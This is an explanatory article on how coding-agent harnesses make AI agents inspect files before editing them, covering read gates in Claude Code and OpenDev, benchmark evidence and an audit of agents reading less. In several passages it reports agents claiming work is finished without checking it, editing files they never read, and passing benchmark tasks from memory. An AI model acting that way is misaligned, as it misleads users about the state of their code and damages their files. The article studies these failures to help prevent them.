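# Making AI agents inspect before they act: tool rules, prompts and verifier passes

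## What it means to make an agent look before it acts

In software work, an AI agent is a large language model that runs in a loop, calling tools and reading what they return until it stops. Programmers use them to repair code, run commands and operate other programs. Agents sometimes change files they have never opened, or report a job as finished without having checked it. Developers have tried to prevent this in several ways, from adding a sentence to the prompt to having a second model review the work, and researchers have begun to measure which of these have an effect.

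### The loop and the harness

*Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes the cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. A program assembles a prompt from standing instructions, a list of available tools and the user's request, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user or a tool call, such as listing the files in a folder. If it returns a tool call, the program runs the call, appends the output to the prompt and sends the longer prompt back. One request can take hundreds of tool calls, and the loop ends when the model returns a message without one.

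The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, supplies the prompts and tools, runs the tool calls and determines what the model sees. Anthropic's *Agent Harness Design* (2026) uses the word in the same way, for the loop, tools, context management and guardrails. A trajectory is the full record of one run, with its messages, calls and results. The basic loop doesn't check whether the last message is true, so a run can end with "I fixed the date parser" when the parser is still broken.

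Suppose a booking program reads "03/04/2026" as 4 March, while its European customers mean 3 April, and someone asks an agent to fix it. A careful agent would find the parsing code in dates.py, open the file, and run the code on that string to reproduce the bug. After making the change, it would try the string again and run the project's tests. The same agent might instead overwrite dates.py based on a guess at its contents and delete a function that other files need. Or it might open the file and change a suspicious format string without first reproducing the bug, when the real fault is a settings file that overrides the format. Or it might make the right edit but include a typo, and stop without running a test that would have caught it.

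An inspection is a step that gathers evidence about the current state of the thing to be changed or judged, such as reading a file or running a test. An unverified action is one taken without the inspection that would show whether it is right, and declaring the task done counts as an action. An unverified action can still be right because models guess well, and much of what follows depends on how often the guess would have been right without an inspection.

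### What counts as having looked

If an agent opens dates.py and a colleague or an automatic formatter then rewrites the file, the agent has a stale read. Harnesses can catch this automatically. Anthropic suggests putting a staleness check in the edit tool. The harness that Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built for their experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* detects outside changes with a content hash, a short fingerprint computed from the file's text.

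It is much harder to check automatically whether the agent looked at the right thing, because the harness can log that a command ran but not whether the command was relevant to the bug. A fresh read of dates.py doesn't help if the fault is in the settings file. Tests can also miss the fault, as when a script that expects 4 March passes on the broken program. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) points out that a test built on a wrong expectation can misdirect the repair.

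Agents may not use what they find when they inspect. In *Agents Explore but Agents Ignore*, Engländer (2026) planted ready-made solutions where agents would come across them. In command-line tasks, the agents found the solutions in 79–81% of runs but used them in only 37–50% of cases. In AppWorld, a benchmark of tasks in simulated apps, the agents saw documentation for a command that returns the complete solution in over 90% of attempts, but exploited it in fewer than 7%. An agent might treat a planted answer as off limits, so these figures may overstate how often agents ignore an ordinary line of code. Still, they show that a record of an agent reading a file is weak evidence that it used what it read when making an edit.

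### How hard a check pushes, and when

The mildest intervention is an instruction, such as "Before modifying an existing file you MUST read it first" in the system prompt of Fan and colleagues' harness. The next mildest is a reminder, which the harness inserts during the run when it detects a particular condition. For example, their harness adds a one-time reminder to change approach after the model makes five identical tool calls in a row. Anthropic advises putting reminders in a new message and leaving the original prompt unchanged, because editing the prompt prevents prompt caching, the reuse of already processed context at a lower price.

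A stronger intervention is to refuse the action. In the same harness, the edit tool rejects any change to a file that the agent has not read in the current session. This kind of rule is a read gate, and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has one too. The model receives the refusal as an ordinary tool result, so it can read the file and try again. The last kind of intervention is a verifier pass, in which a separate model call or agent judges a proposed action or the finished work. Anthropic describes an automatic mode of Claude Code in which a second Claude judges whether each shell command is safe.

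Instructions and reminders depend on the model following them, while a refusal coded into a tool holds whatever the model does, at least for that tool. But such a refusal can depend only on facts that simple code can check, such as whether the model read a file. A second model can judge whether that was the right file to read, though it can be mistaken. Its verdict is only a reminder unless the harness uses it to block the action.

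The other dimension is the moment at which the check falls. Code that a harness runs at a fixed point, such as before a tool call or when the agent tries to stop, is called a hook. For the date bug the possibilities look like this:

| | Before an edit | Before a fix | Before finishing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction | The prompt tells the agent to read dates.py first | The prompt tells it to produce the wrong date first | The prompt tells it to run the tests |
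| Reminder | A note that dates.py has changed since the last read | A note that no script has yet shown the bug | A note that no test has run since the last edit |
| Refusal | The edit tool returns an error | Edits stay locked until a script shows the wrong date | The harness rejects the final message and the loop goes on |
| Second model | It reviews the proposed edit | It judges whether the script triggers the reported bug | It compares the finished change with the request |

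### The two benchmarks

Most of the evidence comes from two sets of tasks. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, has 500 tasks, each built from a resolved issue (a bug report or feature request) in one of 12 open-source Python projects on GitHub. According to OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026), software engineers reviewed 1,699 problems from an earlier collection, with three reviewers for each problem, and kept those that seemed fair. The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and its change must pass every hidden test. Some of these tests fail on the old code and pass once the issue is fixed, while others check that nothing else has broken.

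Terminal-Bench has 89 command-line tasks in versions 2.0 and 2.1, covering software engineering, machine learning, security and system administration. According to *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), each task has a written instruction, a container (an isolated copy of a computer system) to work in, a test suite and a reference solution. One task asks for a text classifier trained on Yelp reviews that is smaller than 150 MB and at least 62% accurate on reviews the agent never sees. Before stopping, an agent could check the file size with one command and estimate the accuracy on data it had held back.

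Terminal-Bench (2026) announced in May that version 2.1 repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. Some depended on outside software that had since changed, some allowed too little time or memory, and some had instructions that did not match the tests. Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* lists Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code at 58.0% on version 2.0 and 70.1% on version 2.1. The repairs alone made this difference, so scores from the two versions are not comparable.

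### Four measures

The compliance rate is the share of runs in which an intervention produced the intended behaviour. The resolution rate is the share of benchmark tasks whose final result passes the benchmark's tests. Cost per task is the average bill for the model's work, which depends on the number of tokens (the word fragments providers bill by) and their price. Elapsed time is how long the run takes.

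An agent can comply with a prompt almost every time without resolving more bugs. Suppose a prompt tells the agent to write a reproduction script, a short program that triggers the reported bug, before it changes anything, and we test it on 100 bugs like the date bug. Without the prompt, the agent writes a script for 10 bugs and resolves 70 of the 100. With the prompt, it writes one for 95 and still resolves 70, so compliance is 95% and the gain is zero.

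The 85 tasks where behaviour changed help explain this. On 60 of them the agent succeeded both times, because the fault was plain from the code and the script confirmed what the model had already worked out. On 17 it failed both times, writing a faulty repair even after it saw the wrong date come out. Four tasks went from failure to success, and four from success to failure. An inspection can only turn a failure into a success if the agent failed because it hadn't inspected, and there may be few such tasks.

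Chen and colleagues found almost exactly this with GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model. A prompt asking for new test files changed the model's behaviour on 93.2% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks, but the model resolved 359 of the 500 tasks both with and without it.

Cost and time also vary independently. On Vals AI's *SWE-bench Verified* leaderboard of 1 September 2026, Claude Opus 5 resolved 97.0% of tasks at $1.29 and nearly ten minutes per task, while DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 resolved 96.4% at $0.10 and four minutes per task.

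### What a paired comparison can show

The usual experiment runs an agent on the same tasks with and without the intervention. Each task serves as its own control, since its difficulty is the same in both conditions. If the agent solves *b* tasks only with the intervention and *c* tasks only without it, the resolution rate over *n* tasks changes by (*b* − *c*)/*n*. Tasks with the same outcome in both conditions don't affect this difference. Chen and colleagues and Fan and colleagues both apply the exact McNemar test, which gives the probability that fair coin tosses would split the *b* + *c* tasks with changed outcomes at least as unevenly.

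The split between gained and lost tasks has to be fairly lopsided to pass the test's customary 5% threshold. GPT-5.2 gained 27 tasks and lost 27. With 54 changed tasks, it would have had to gain at least 35 and lose no more than 19, a net gain of 3.2 percentage points. If the same proportion of Terminal-Bench's 89 tasks changed, a model would have to gain nine of about ten changed tasks and lose only one, a net gain of 9 points. Fan and colleagues found that giving one model a bare command line instead of a full set of tools raised its SWE-bench Verified score by a statistically significant 3.6 points, while a larger rise of 5.6 points on Terminal-Bench was not significant.

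Pairing also does not remove the agent's own randomness. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified and found that the score from a single run per task varied by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Setting the model's sampling temperature, which controls random variation in its output, to zero did not eliminate this variation. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026) cites a calculation that detecting a gain of 2 points takes about 9 runs of the benchmark, and a gain of 1 point about 36.

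Chen et al. and Fan et al. ran each condition only once per task, so their null results are imprecise. For GPT-5.2, the 95% confidence interval runs from a loss of 2.8 points to a gain of 2.8. Chen et al. also took their baselines from published runs, some of which used an earlier release of the harness or a different provider, so they do not attribute the differences to the prompt alone.

### How much room is left

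Claude Opus 5 scored 97.0% on SWE-bench Verified, leaving 15 of the 500 tasks unresolved. Perfect checking could add at most 3 points, which would be indistinguishable from noise in a single run. Vals AI has stopped running the benchmark on new models because scores have saturated.

A second problem with using SWE-bench Verified to study inspection is that models may pass its tasks from memory. OpenAI audited 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently and judged at least 59.4% of them, about 82, to have material flaws in their tests or descriptions. In one, the hidden tests import a function called get_annotation, a name the task description never mentions, so a correct fix under another name fails. The best models now pass most of those tasks too, possibly in part because they remember them. OpenAI found that every frontier model it tested could reproduce the original fix or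 details of the problem text for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2, shown a fragment of one issue, returned the exact change to the login code of Django, a web framework. An agent that remembers the fix can edit a file it never opened and still pass, so SWE-bench Verified probably understates how much inspection helps on unfamiliar code.

Terminal-Bench 2.1 leaves somewhat more room for improvement. Vals AI's *Terminal-Bench 2.1* results of 1 October 2026 put Claude Opus 5.5 first at 87.64% and GPT-6 Astra second at 87.27%. The top entry on the official leaderboard, Harbor's *Terminal-Bench 2.1*, scores 87.4% ± 1.8 points. Scores at this level are equivalent to failing about 11 tasks. The benchmark's team reports that every task has been solved by at least one agent, so those failures are in principle avoidable. Vals AI has retired this version too, in favour of Terminal-Bench 4.0, where Snorkel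 AI lists a best score of 64.8%.

The controlled experiments mostly used models that scored well below these ceilings. The six models that Chen and colleagues studied resolved between 60.0% and 74.4% of the tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so each failed at least 128 tasks on which better inspection might have helped.

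## Claude Code's rule that a file must be read before it is edited

Anthropic's documentation is detailed enough to reconstruct Claude Code's rule that a file must be read before it is edited, and the steps by which the company relaxed that rule during 2026.

Edit tools have rejected bad calls since at least 2024. In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) gave their agent an edit command that ran a syntax checker on each change and rejected any that introduced an error. Using GPT-4 Turbo, the agent resolved 18.0% of the 300 tasks in SWE-bench Lite, an older benchmark related to SWE-bench Verified, compared with 15.0% without the checker, a difference of nine tasks. The syntax checker inspects the new text, whereas Claude Code's rule checks whether the agent has already read the file.

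### How a read gate works

The harness keeps a table of the files that the agent has read in the current session, and consults it whenever the model calls the edit tool:

1. After each successful read, the harness stores the file's path, together with the time of the read or a fingerprint of the contents.
2. When the model asks for an edit, the harness looks up the path.
3. If the table has no entry for that path, the harness leaves the file alone and returns an error telling the model to read it first.
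4. If there is an entry but the file has changed since, the harness returns an error asking for a fresh read.
5. Otherwise it makes the edit and updates the entry to the new version of the file.

A refusal costs the agent one wasted call, compared with an agent that read the file first.

The update at the end is easy to forget. The edit changes the file, so without the update the file would be newer than the harness's record, and the harness would refuse the agent's next edit to it. Paths also need care, because src/dates.py and ./src/dates.py are the same file, but a table that stored paths as typed would have two entries for it.

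Southbridge Research's *File Editing AI Assisted Code Modification*, an outside analysis of Claude Code, describes much the same sequence. The edit tool first checks whether the model has read the file, then whether the file has changed since. Next it searches for the passage the model wants to replace and counts how often it occurs. Finally, it checks whether the edit would change anything. Any failed check produces an error, and a successful edit updates the stored record.

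If a person has to approve the edit, time passes between the check and the write. According to finisky's *Why Claude Code's Edit Tool Doesn't Mangle Your Files*, Claude Code validates an edit before showing the permission dialog and writes the file after the user approves. A formatter can rewrite the file while the user is deciding, so a harness should compare the file with its record again just before writing.

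### Timestamps and content hashes

To see whether a file has changed since the last read, a harness can compare times or contents. OpenDev, an open-source coding agent for the terminal, compares times. Bui (2026), in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal*, gives the exact rule in a technical report from March. After every successful read, OpenDev stores the current time under the session and the file's path. Before an edit, it asks the operating system when the file last changed, and it goes ahead only if

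modification time ≤ time of read + 50 milliseconds.

The 50 milliseconds allow for imprecise timestamps. The usual disk formats on Windows and Linux record times to less than a millisecond, but network drives add some jitter, and FAT32, an old format still used on memory cards and USB sticks, rounds to two seconds, which is more than the allowance covers. If the system rounds down, a file changed one second after the read can get a timestamp from before it, and the edit goes through.

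A timestamp can also change when the text has not, as when a formatter saves a file without altering it. The harness then requires an unnecessary read, which does little harm. Missing a real change is worse, and this can happen because some copying and unpacking tools preserve a file's original timestamp. If a colleague uses one to restore last month's dates.py from a backup, the contents change but the timestamp is old, so OpenDev's comparison does not detect the change.

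A content hash, as in Fan and colleagues' harness, avoids both errors because it depends only on the text. It requires reading the whole file again at every edit, but a tool that replaces text has to load the file anyway, so hashing adds almost no work for ordinary source code. OpenDev's choice of timestamps is therefore a little hard to justify on efficiency alone.

Neither method records how much of the file the model saw. By default, OpenDev's read tool returns at most 2,000 lines, and when the content exceeds 30,000 characters it returns only the first 10,000 and the last 10,000. The read still succeeds and creates an entry, so an agent can have a fresh read of a long file on record without having seen the middle.

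OpenDev supplements the tool's staleness check with other protections. It also instructs the agent in its prompt to read before editing, which Bui treats as a separate layer of safety. A lock on each path prevents OpenDev's own writes to the same file from running simultaneously, but it doesn't stop a person from changing the file in a text editor.

### Replacing a passage and overwriting a file

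Coding agents usually have one tool for replacing a passage and another for writing a whole file. In Claude Code these are Edit and Write. Edit replaces an old string with a new one. Write takes the full new contents of a file and overwrites whatever the file held before.

A wrong guess about a file's contents does more damage when the agent overwrites the file than when it replaces a line. Suppose dates.py has three functions, but the agent hasn't opened it and acts as if it has two. If the agent tries to replace a line that doesn't exist, the edit fails and the file is unchanged. If it overwrites the file with its own version of the two functions, the third is lost, and the agent gets no sign of this until another part of the program fails.

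OpenDev forbids overwriting files. Its write_file tool only creates new files, and if the path already exists, it returns an error directing the agent to edit_file. Bui calls accidental overwriting a common failure when agents rebuild files from memory. The ban applies even to an agent that has just read the whole file. That agent must either make its changes through edits, which is tedious if nearly every line must change, or delete the old file with a shell command and create a new one, which defeats the purpose of the ban.

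Claude Code has always allowed an overwrite after a read. Requiring a read first matters more for an overwrite than for a replacement, because a call to Write contains no old text for the harness to compare with the file.

### Claude Code's three checks

Anthropic's *Tools reference* describes the rule as it stood on 21 September 2026. Claude Code first turns away any path that the user has barred Claude from reading. An edit then has to pass three checks:

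- **Prior read.** The agent has read the file in the current conversation, subject to the exceptions below.
- **Match.** The old string occurs in the file exactly as written. Edit does no approximate matching, so one space too many is enough to fail.
- **Uniqueness.** The old string occurs exactly once. If it occurs more often, the model has to quote more of the surrounding text or set an option, replace_all, that changes every occurrence.

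The exact-match requirement already tests whether the model knows the text it wants to replace. An agent that has not opened dates.py might guess that it contains the line `return datetime.strptime(text, "%m/%d/%Y")`, which parses a date with the month first. If the file has `value` where the agent wrote `text`, the edit fails. The more characters the model has to supply, the less likely it is to guess them all correctly. A short string such as `return None` is easy to guess, but it also tends to occur several times in a file, in which case the uniqueness check stops the edit. To pass that check, the model has to quote neighbouring lines, which it would also have to guess.

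A match is in one respect better evidence than a read record, because it shows that the quoted passage is in the file now. The agent may have read the file a hundred calls ago, and the file may have changed since.

But the match covers only that passage. An agent could quote the strptime line and not know that a function further down depends on the American order of day and month. A full read would at least have shown the model that function. The replace_all option weakens the test further, since a model can easily guess `"%m/%d/%Y"` and change every occurrence, including one that formats invoices for American customers. A model may also be able to quote well-known open-source code from its training data, as OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified suggests.

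OpenDev matches text much more loosely. Bui reports that models often supply old text whose indentation or trailing spaces differ slightly from the file's, because they reconstruct code instead of copying it. OpenDev therefore tries up to nine ways of finding the passage. It starts with an exact match, then allows differences in whitespace, indentation or escape characters, and can also use the surrounding lines as anchors. It stops at the first success and refuses the edit if the match is ambiguous. An earlier version tried only an exact match and a match that ignored surrounding whitespace, and it was the largest source of "content not found" errors. Bui reports, without giving a count, that the nine passes resolved the vast majority of failed edits.

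Approximate matching involves a trade-off that Bui's account leaves implicit. It saves the agent failed calls by accepting text that the model got slightly wrong. A successful match is then weaker evidence that the model has seen the current file, which makes the staleness check more important.

After each edit, OpenDev also waits up to three seconds for a language server, a program that analyses code as an editor would, and includes up to 20 errors in the tool's reply to the model. It keeps edits that SWE-agent would have rejected. Claude Code does something similar for users who install a language server plugin.

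### What counts as a read

The agent doesn't have to use Claude Code's Read tool. Some shell commands also satisfy the check, provided that they show a single file:

| What the agent does | Does it count as a read? |
|---|---|
| Read returns the whole file | Yes |
| Read is too long for the token limit and returns the first page with a "PARTIAL view" notice | No |
| `cat`, `nl`, `bat`, `batcat`, `head` or `tail` on one file | Yes |
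| `sed -n` with a range of lines on one file | Yes |
| `grep`, `egrep`, `fgrep` or `rg` on one file | Yes |
| One of these commands with a pipe or redirect | No |
| Any other shell command | No |

Claude Code sensibly excludes all pipes and redirects, because a harness can't easily tell the harmless ones from those that keep the agent from seeing the file's contents. For example, `cat dates.py | wc -l` shows the agent only the number of lines, and `cat dates.py > copy.py` shows it nothing. A short Python script that prints the whole file does not count as a read either, although the model would see every line.

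The commands that do count satisfy the rule even when they show only part of the file. An agent that runs `head -n 5 dates.py` may then edit line 300, and one that searches for strptime and sees a single line may edit any other line. The same shell commands also satisfy the requirement for Write, so by the letter of the rule an older model can look at five lines and then replace the entire file.

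The rule accepts excerpts such as those from head or grep, so it does not require the model to have seen the whole file. Yet it excludes partial views, even though the first page of a long file may show far more text than a grep. The reason may be that an agent expects an excerpt when it runs head or grep, but gets a partial view after trying to read the whole file. It may then carry on as if it had everything, even though the notice gives the amount that is missing. On this interpretation, the rule is meant to prevent edits based on a mistaken picture of the file, and the model decides how much to read.

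Alternatively, Anthropic may simply have kept an earlier behavior. According to the Claude Code changelog (Anthropic, 2026), a whole-file read above the token limit produced an error until 19 May 2026, when Anthropic replaced the error with a truncated first page. The failed read would not have counted as reading the file. The documentation does not show which explanation is right.

### How Anthropic loosened the rule in 2026

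In January, Anthropic made Claude prefer Read, Edit and Write to shell commands such as cat and sed, according to the release notes in *github anthropics/claude-code v2.1.21*. On 22 April, however, it removed the separate search tools from the native macOS and Linux versions of Claude Code and had the agent search through the shell instead, which saved a round trip. Agents on those versions would now often see the relevant lines of a file in the output of a shell command. A check that accepted only the Read tool would refuse their edits even though they had seen those lines.

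On 19 May, Claude Code began counting head and tail as reads. The changelog lists this under "Fewer spurious tool errors during search", which is the clearest reason Anthropic has given for any loosening of the rule. Single-file grep, egrep and fgrep followed in version 2.1.160 at the start of June. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.159 to v2.1.160 Major Updates*, a summary for the Japanese company Classmethod, comments that this reduces redundant reads and makes responses more efficient. That is plausible, since a grep followed by a compulsory Read puts the same lines into the context twice, but Ishikawa offers no measurement.

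Version 2.1.208, released on 13 July, changed more than the list of commands. Until then, Claude Code had refused every edit to a file that the agent had not read in the conversation, or that had changed on disk after the read. Anthropic now distinguishes by model and by situation:

| Situation | Claude Opus 4.6, Haiku 4.5 and older models | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Edit to a file the agent has not read | Read required | Allowed if the Read tool is available and reading the file would need no permission prompt |
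| Edit to a file that changed after the read | Allowed if the old string matches the current text exactly and unambiguously, and Claude Code can read the file without a prompt | Same |
| Write over a file the agent has not read | Read required | Allowed on the same conditions as an edit to an unread file, since version 2.1.228 |
| Write over a file the agent has seen only in a partial view | Read required | Read required |
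| Write over an unread Jupyter notebook (a document that mixes code with its output) | Read required | Read required |

The match and uniqueness checks still apply to every edit. Anthropic's description of how the tool handles files that changed after a read isn't limited to particular models, so older models appear to benefit too. After an edit to such a file, the tool's reply includes a notice that the file contains other changes, so that Claude can read it again before making an edit that depends on the surrounding text. If the old string is out of date, or occurs more than once without replace_all, the agent has to read the file again before editing it.

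Files often change while an agent is working, because many projects run a formatter or a linter (a program that finds and sometimes fixes stylistic errors) after each save. A linter can modify many files at once, and the changelog for 1 May records a limit on the total size of the reminders Claude Code sends when this happens. Under the old rule, Claude Code had to reread each modified file before editing it, even if the formatter had only moved a blank line 200 lines away from the edit. Ishikawa (2026), in *Claude Code v2.1.208 Major Updates*, lists the change for modified files as a fix for a bug that made edits fail even when the target text matched uniquely.

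The condition about permission prompts is probably meant to stop a model from learning what is in files it has no permission to read, though Anthropic does not state a purpose. Whether an edit succeeds reveals whether a certain string is in the file, so without the condition, a model could use edits to test guesses about a file of passwords.

On 11 August, version 2.1.228 extended the looser treatment to Write. A newer model can now overwrite a file it has never seen, but if it has seen only the first page, it must read the file properly first. This difference makes more sense if the rule is meant to stop agents from acting on a mistaken idea of what a file contains. An agent that overwrites an unseen file may well intend to replace all of it, while an agent that has read one page may intend to keep the rest and fail to reproduce it. But an agent can also overwrite an unseen file because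 it wrongly believes it remembers the contents, which is the failure that led OpenDev to ban overwriting.

According to Anthropic's changelog, a second Read of an unchanged file has returned the contents again since 3 November. Previously, the tool could return a short note that the file had not changed since the last read. An agent that rereads a passage before editing it now gets the actual text, though this uses more tokens.

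### The reasons Anthropic gives

Anthropic's reference gives this reason for allowing edits to files that have changed: "Matching against the file's current content keeps this safe". The argument is sound in that if the old string is in the file exactly once, Edit will replace only that passage, whatever else has changed. It also works fairly well for an unread file, because an edit based on a wrong guess about the file's text will fail to match. The match guarantees that Edit replaces the passage the model specified, but the new text may still be wrong for the program around it.

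The argument fails for Write, because an overwrite has no old string. According to the changelog, version 2.1.228 made Write consistent with "the Edit tool's rules". This is convenient for a model that uses both tools, but Edit's rules were safe because of a check that Write lacks. Protection against a bad overwrite of an unread file then depends mostly on the newer models' judgement, together with any backup or version history the user keeps.

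Anthropic has not explained why the cut-off falls after Opus 4.6 and Haiku 4.5, and its weekly digest for 13–17 July (Anthropic, 2026) does not mention the change to Edit. Its reasoning may have been similar to that behind another change to Claude Code. In August, Anthropic stopped giving its to-do list tools by default to Opus 4.8, Sonnet 5, Fable 5, Mythos 5 and their successors, explaining that these models keep track of long jobs without a written checklist and that the tools take up context. The two cut-offs differ, however, because Opus 4.7 keeps the to-do tools but counts as a newer model for the read gate.

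Neither the reference nor the release notes give figures on how often the gate refused an edit, how often a refusal prevented a mistake, or how newer models performed after July. For the older models, the gate ensures that every call to Edit on an existing file follows some recorded look at it, but the effect on the resolution rate is unknown. Comparing Claude Code before and after version 2.1.208 would not isolate that effect, because by Ishikawa's count the release contained 45 changes. The harness study by Fan and colleagues comes closer, but it compares a whole set of tools, including the read gate, with a bare command line.

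## What read gates miss and how they fail

Until July 2026, Claude Code refused every edit to a file that the agent had not read in the current conversation. In April, a user reported from an analysis of session logs that about one edit in three was to a file the agent had not recently read. This can happen because a read early in a long session satisfies the gate until the file changes. Other agents had the opposite problem that spring, as their gates refused hundreds of edits in a row.

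### Laurenzo's audit of Claude Code

Stella Laurenzo, a senior director of AI at the chip company AMD, filed issue 42796 in Claude Code's GitHub repository on 2 April 2026. According to vibecodehq's *An AMD Director Documented Claude Code's Quality Collapse*, she titled it "Claude Code is unusable for complex engineering tasks with the Feb updates". The data came from her collaborator Ben Vanik, who posted the full text as *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows* (2026). Claude Opus 4.6 analyzed 6,852 session files, containing 234,760 tool calls, from agents that worked on compilers and graphics drivers between 30 January and 1 April.

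| | 30 January – 12 February | 13 February – 7 March | 8 – 23 March |
|---|---|---|---|
| File reads per edit | 6.6 | 2.8 | 2.0 |
| Edits without a prior read | 72 | 3,476 | 5,028 |
| Share of all edits | 6.2% | 24.2% | 33.7% |

The text describes the kind of damage a read gate should prevent. The agent inserted new declarations between a comment and the function it described, and wrote code that already existed elsewhere in the same file. Users interrupted the agent 0.9 times per 1,000 tool calls in the first period and 5.9 times in the third.

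The drop in reads per edit is large and shows up in most weeks, so it is probably real, but the baseline of 6.6 is a weak estimate of what was normal. If 72 edits make up 6.2%, the first period had only about 1,160 edits, compared with some 14,900 in the third. Reads per edit were also already falling within the first period, from 21.8 in its first days to 5.2 in the week of 9 February. Vanik's work changed too, from one to three sessions at a time on two parts of one project in February to five to ten or more across ten projects in March. A different mix of tasks can change how much an agent reads even if the model stays the same.

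### How an agent edits an "unread" file under a strict gate

Vanik's text counts an edit as unread if the model had not read the file "in its recent tool history", but doesn't give the length of that history. Claude Code's gate accepted a read from anywhere in the conversation. Suppose an agent reads dates.py at its 40th tool call and edits it at its 400th. The gate allows the edit if nothing else has changed the file, but the audit counts it as unread for any window shorter than 360 calls. The published figures don't show how many of the 5,028 edits were cases like this.

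Edits could also appear as unread in the audit for other reasons. A read gate normally updates its record after each successful edit, so an agent can read a file once and then edit it ten times. With a short window, the audit would count the later edits as unread. The same applies to edits to a file the agent created itself. If the audit counted attempted edits, it included those the gate refused, since a refused call still appears in the log.

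Files viewed through the shell do not explain the figure. Anthropic's *Changelog* (2026) shows that `cat` and `sed -n` first counted as reads on 1 April, after the third period had ended.

The 33.7% is therefore some evidence of how little the gate requires in a long session, but no evidence that it let through edits it should have refused. A harness usually summarises the early part of a long conversation to make room, and the summary may drop the text of a file. The record of reads is kept outside the model's context, so unless the harness clears that record, the gate still treats the file as read when its text is no longer in context.

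### Anthropic's explanation

Other users were complaining too, as Axios' *Anthropic's AI downgrade stings power users* (2026) reported. On 23 April Anthropic published a postmortem, *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, which traced the complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium, because long thinking sometimes made the program appear frozen. It reversed this on 7 April.
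- On 26 March, it began clearing old reasoning from sessions that had been idle for over an hour. The code should have done this once, but a bug made it do so on every later turn, and the agent lost track of why it had made its earlier edits. Anthropic fixed the bug on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it added a prompt instruction limiting the text between tool calls to 25 words. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

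Only the first of these overlaps with the weeks of 8–23 March. The second overlaps with only the last few days of the audit's data, and the third came after the data ended. Most of the fall in reading came earlier. Reads per edit were down to 2.8 by the week of 16 February, more than two weeks before Anthropic lowered the default effort.

In the postmortem, Anthropic doesn't mention reads per edit, edits to unread files, the read gate or adaptive thinking, which lets the model decide how long to think on each turn. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had named adaptive thinking in his reply to Laurenzo on 6 April. According to vibecodehq, he said it arrived with Opus 4.6 on 9 February and sometimes gave a turn too little reasoning. That date fits the fall in reading better than any of the three dates in the postmortem. It also means part of the audit's baseline probably comes from an older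 model.

Laurenzo replied that no combination of effort settings her team had tested stopped the agent from preferring the easiest path. *The Claude Code Nerf*, a commentary on the affair, adds that the team was already running at maximum effort. If so, the lower default wouldn't have affected its sessions.

The audit's theory is that the model read less because it thought less. Using a signature attached to each thinking block, Vanik estimated that the median length of the model's thinking had fallen from about 2,200 characters to 720 by late February. Cherny replied that hiding the thinking from users, which began in March, did not reduce it. That addresses one of the audit's suspicions but does not explain the earlier decline. Anthropic has not published figures on how much Claude Code read during those months, so the cause remains unsettled.

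### The file, the function and the rest of the program

A gate that required a recent read would still cover only the file the agent is editing. If an agent changes the date parser in dates.py, it may break the invoice code that calls the parser or a test that expects the old format. The agent can pass the gate by reading dates.py without opening either of those other files.

Kim, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Coherence Collapse*, measured how far agents got before they failed. They compared each run with the reference fix, the change that the project's developers made. For files, they calculated

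recall = relevant files the agent opened ÷ all relevant files,

where a relevant file is one that the reference fix changes. They did the same for the functions the agent saw and the functions it edited. They then sorted each failed run by the first of these three figures to fall below one half. Besides SWE-bench Verified they used PolyBench Verified, which has 382 tasks in Python, Java, JavaScript and TypeScript. The results for GPT-5 in SWE-agent were:

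| Where the failed run fell short | SWE-bench Verified (163 runs) | PolyBench Verified (208 runs) |
|---|---|---|
| Opened fewer than half of the relevant files | 6.7% | 18.8% |
| Opened the files, but saw fewer than half of the relevant functions | 4.3% | 41.3% |
| Saw the functions, but edited fewer than half of them | 20.9% | 8.7% |
| Edited at least half of the right functions, but got the fix wrong | 68.1% | 31.2% |

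A gate that works by file can't catch the failures in the second row. On PolyBench, two in five of GPT-5's failed runs opened the right files without seeing the right code in them, and a read gate would have accepted those reads. A gate also can't catch the failures in the first row if the agent never tries to edit the files it missed, because there is no edit to refuse.

The last row shows that on SWE-bench Verified the agent usually saw the right functions and still wrote a wrong fix, which limits what any reading rule could achieve there. Some of these agents might have done better if they had also read callers and tests, but this method can't detect that because it counts only code that the reference fix changes.

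Kim and colleagues also examined 914 of these wrong fixes, from all seven models they tested. In 97, the agent had written something close to the reference fix and then spoiled it with later edits. In five of the 97, it had written the reference fix exactly, and all five earlier versions passed the benchmark's tests when the researchers resubmitted them. A read gate allows these harmful edits because it treats an agent that has just edited a file as knowing the file's current contents.

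The gap also appears when agents write tests. *Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests* (2026) describes a run on the minisketch software library. The agent read the public interface and the code that chooses among eight implementations, but opened none of the eight. Its finished tests ran all of them. Because the agent could run the implementations without editing them, a read gate would not have required it to read them.

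The evidence that agents should read much more is mixed. In *What Context Does a Coding Agent Actually Need to Act?*, Sam-Bodden (2026) told the model where to make each edit and varied only the surrounding code. Across 70 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that involved several files, the model resolved no more issues when given outlines of the rest of each file than when the rest was left out (p = 0.75). Compressed context also did as well as whole files, using 19,000 context tokens per resolved issue instead of 94,000. A rule that forced agents to read every file in full would therefore waste a lot of money. The experiment provides less evidence about callers and tests, because an agent often has to read those to find where the edit belongs, and Sam-Bodden supplied that location.

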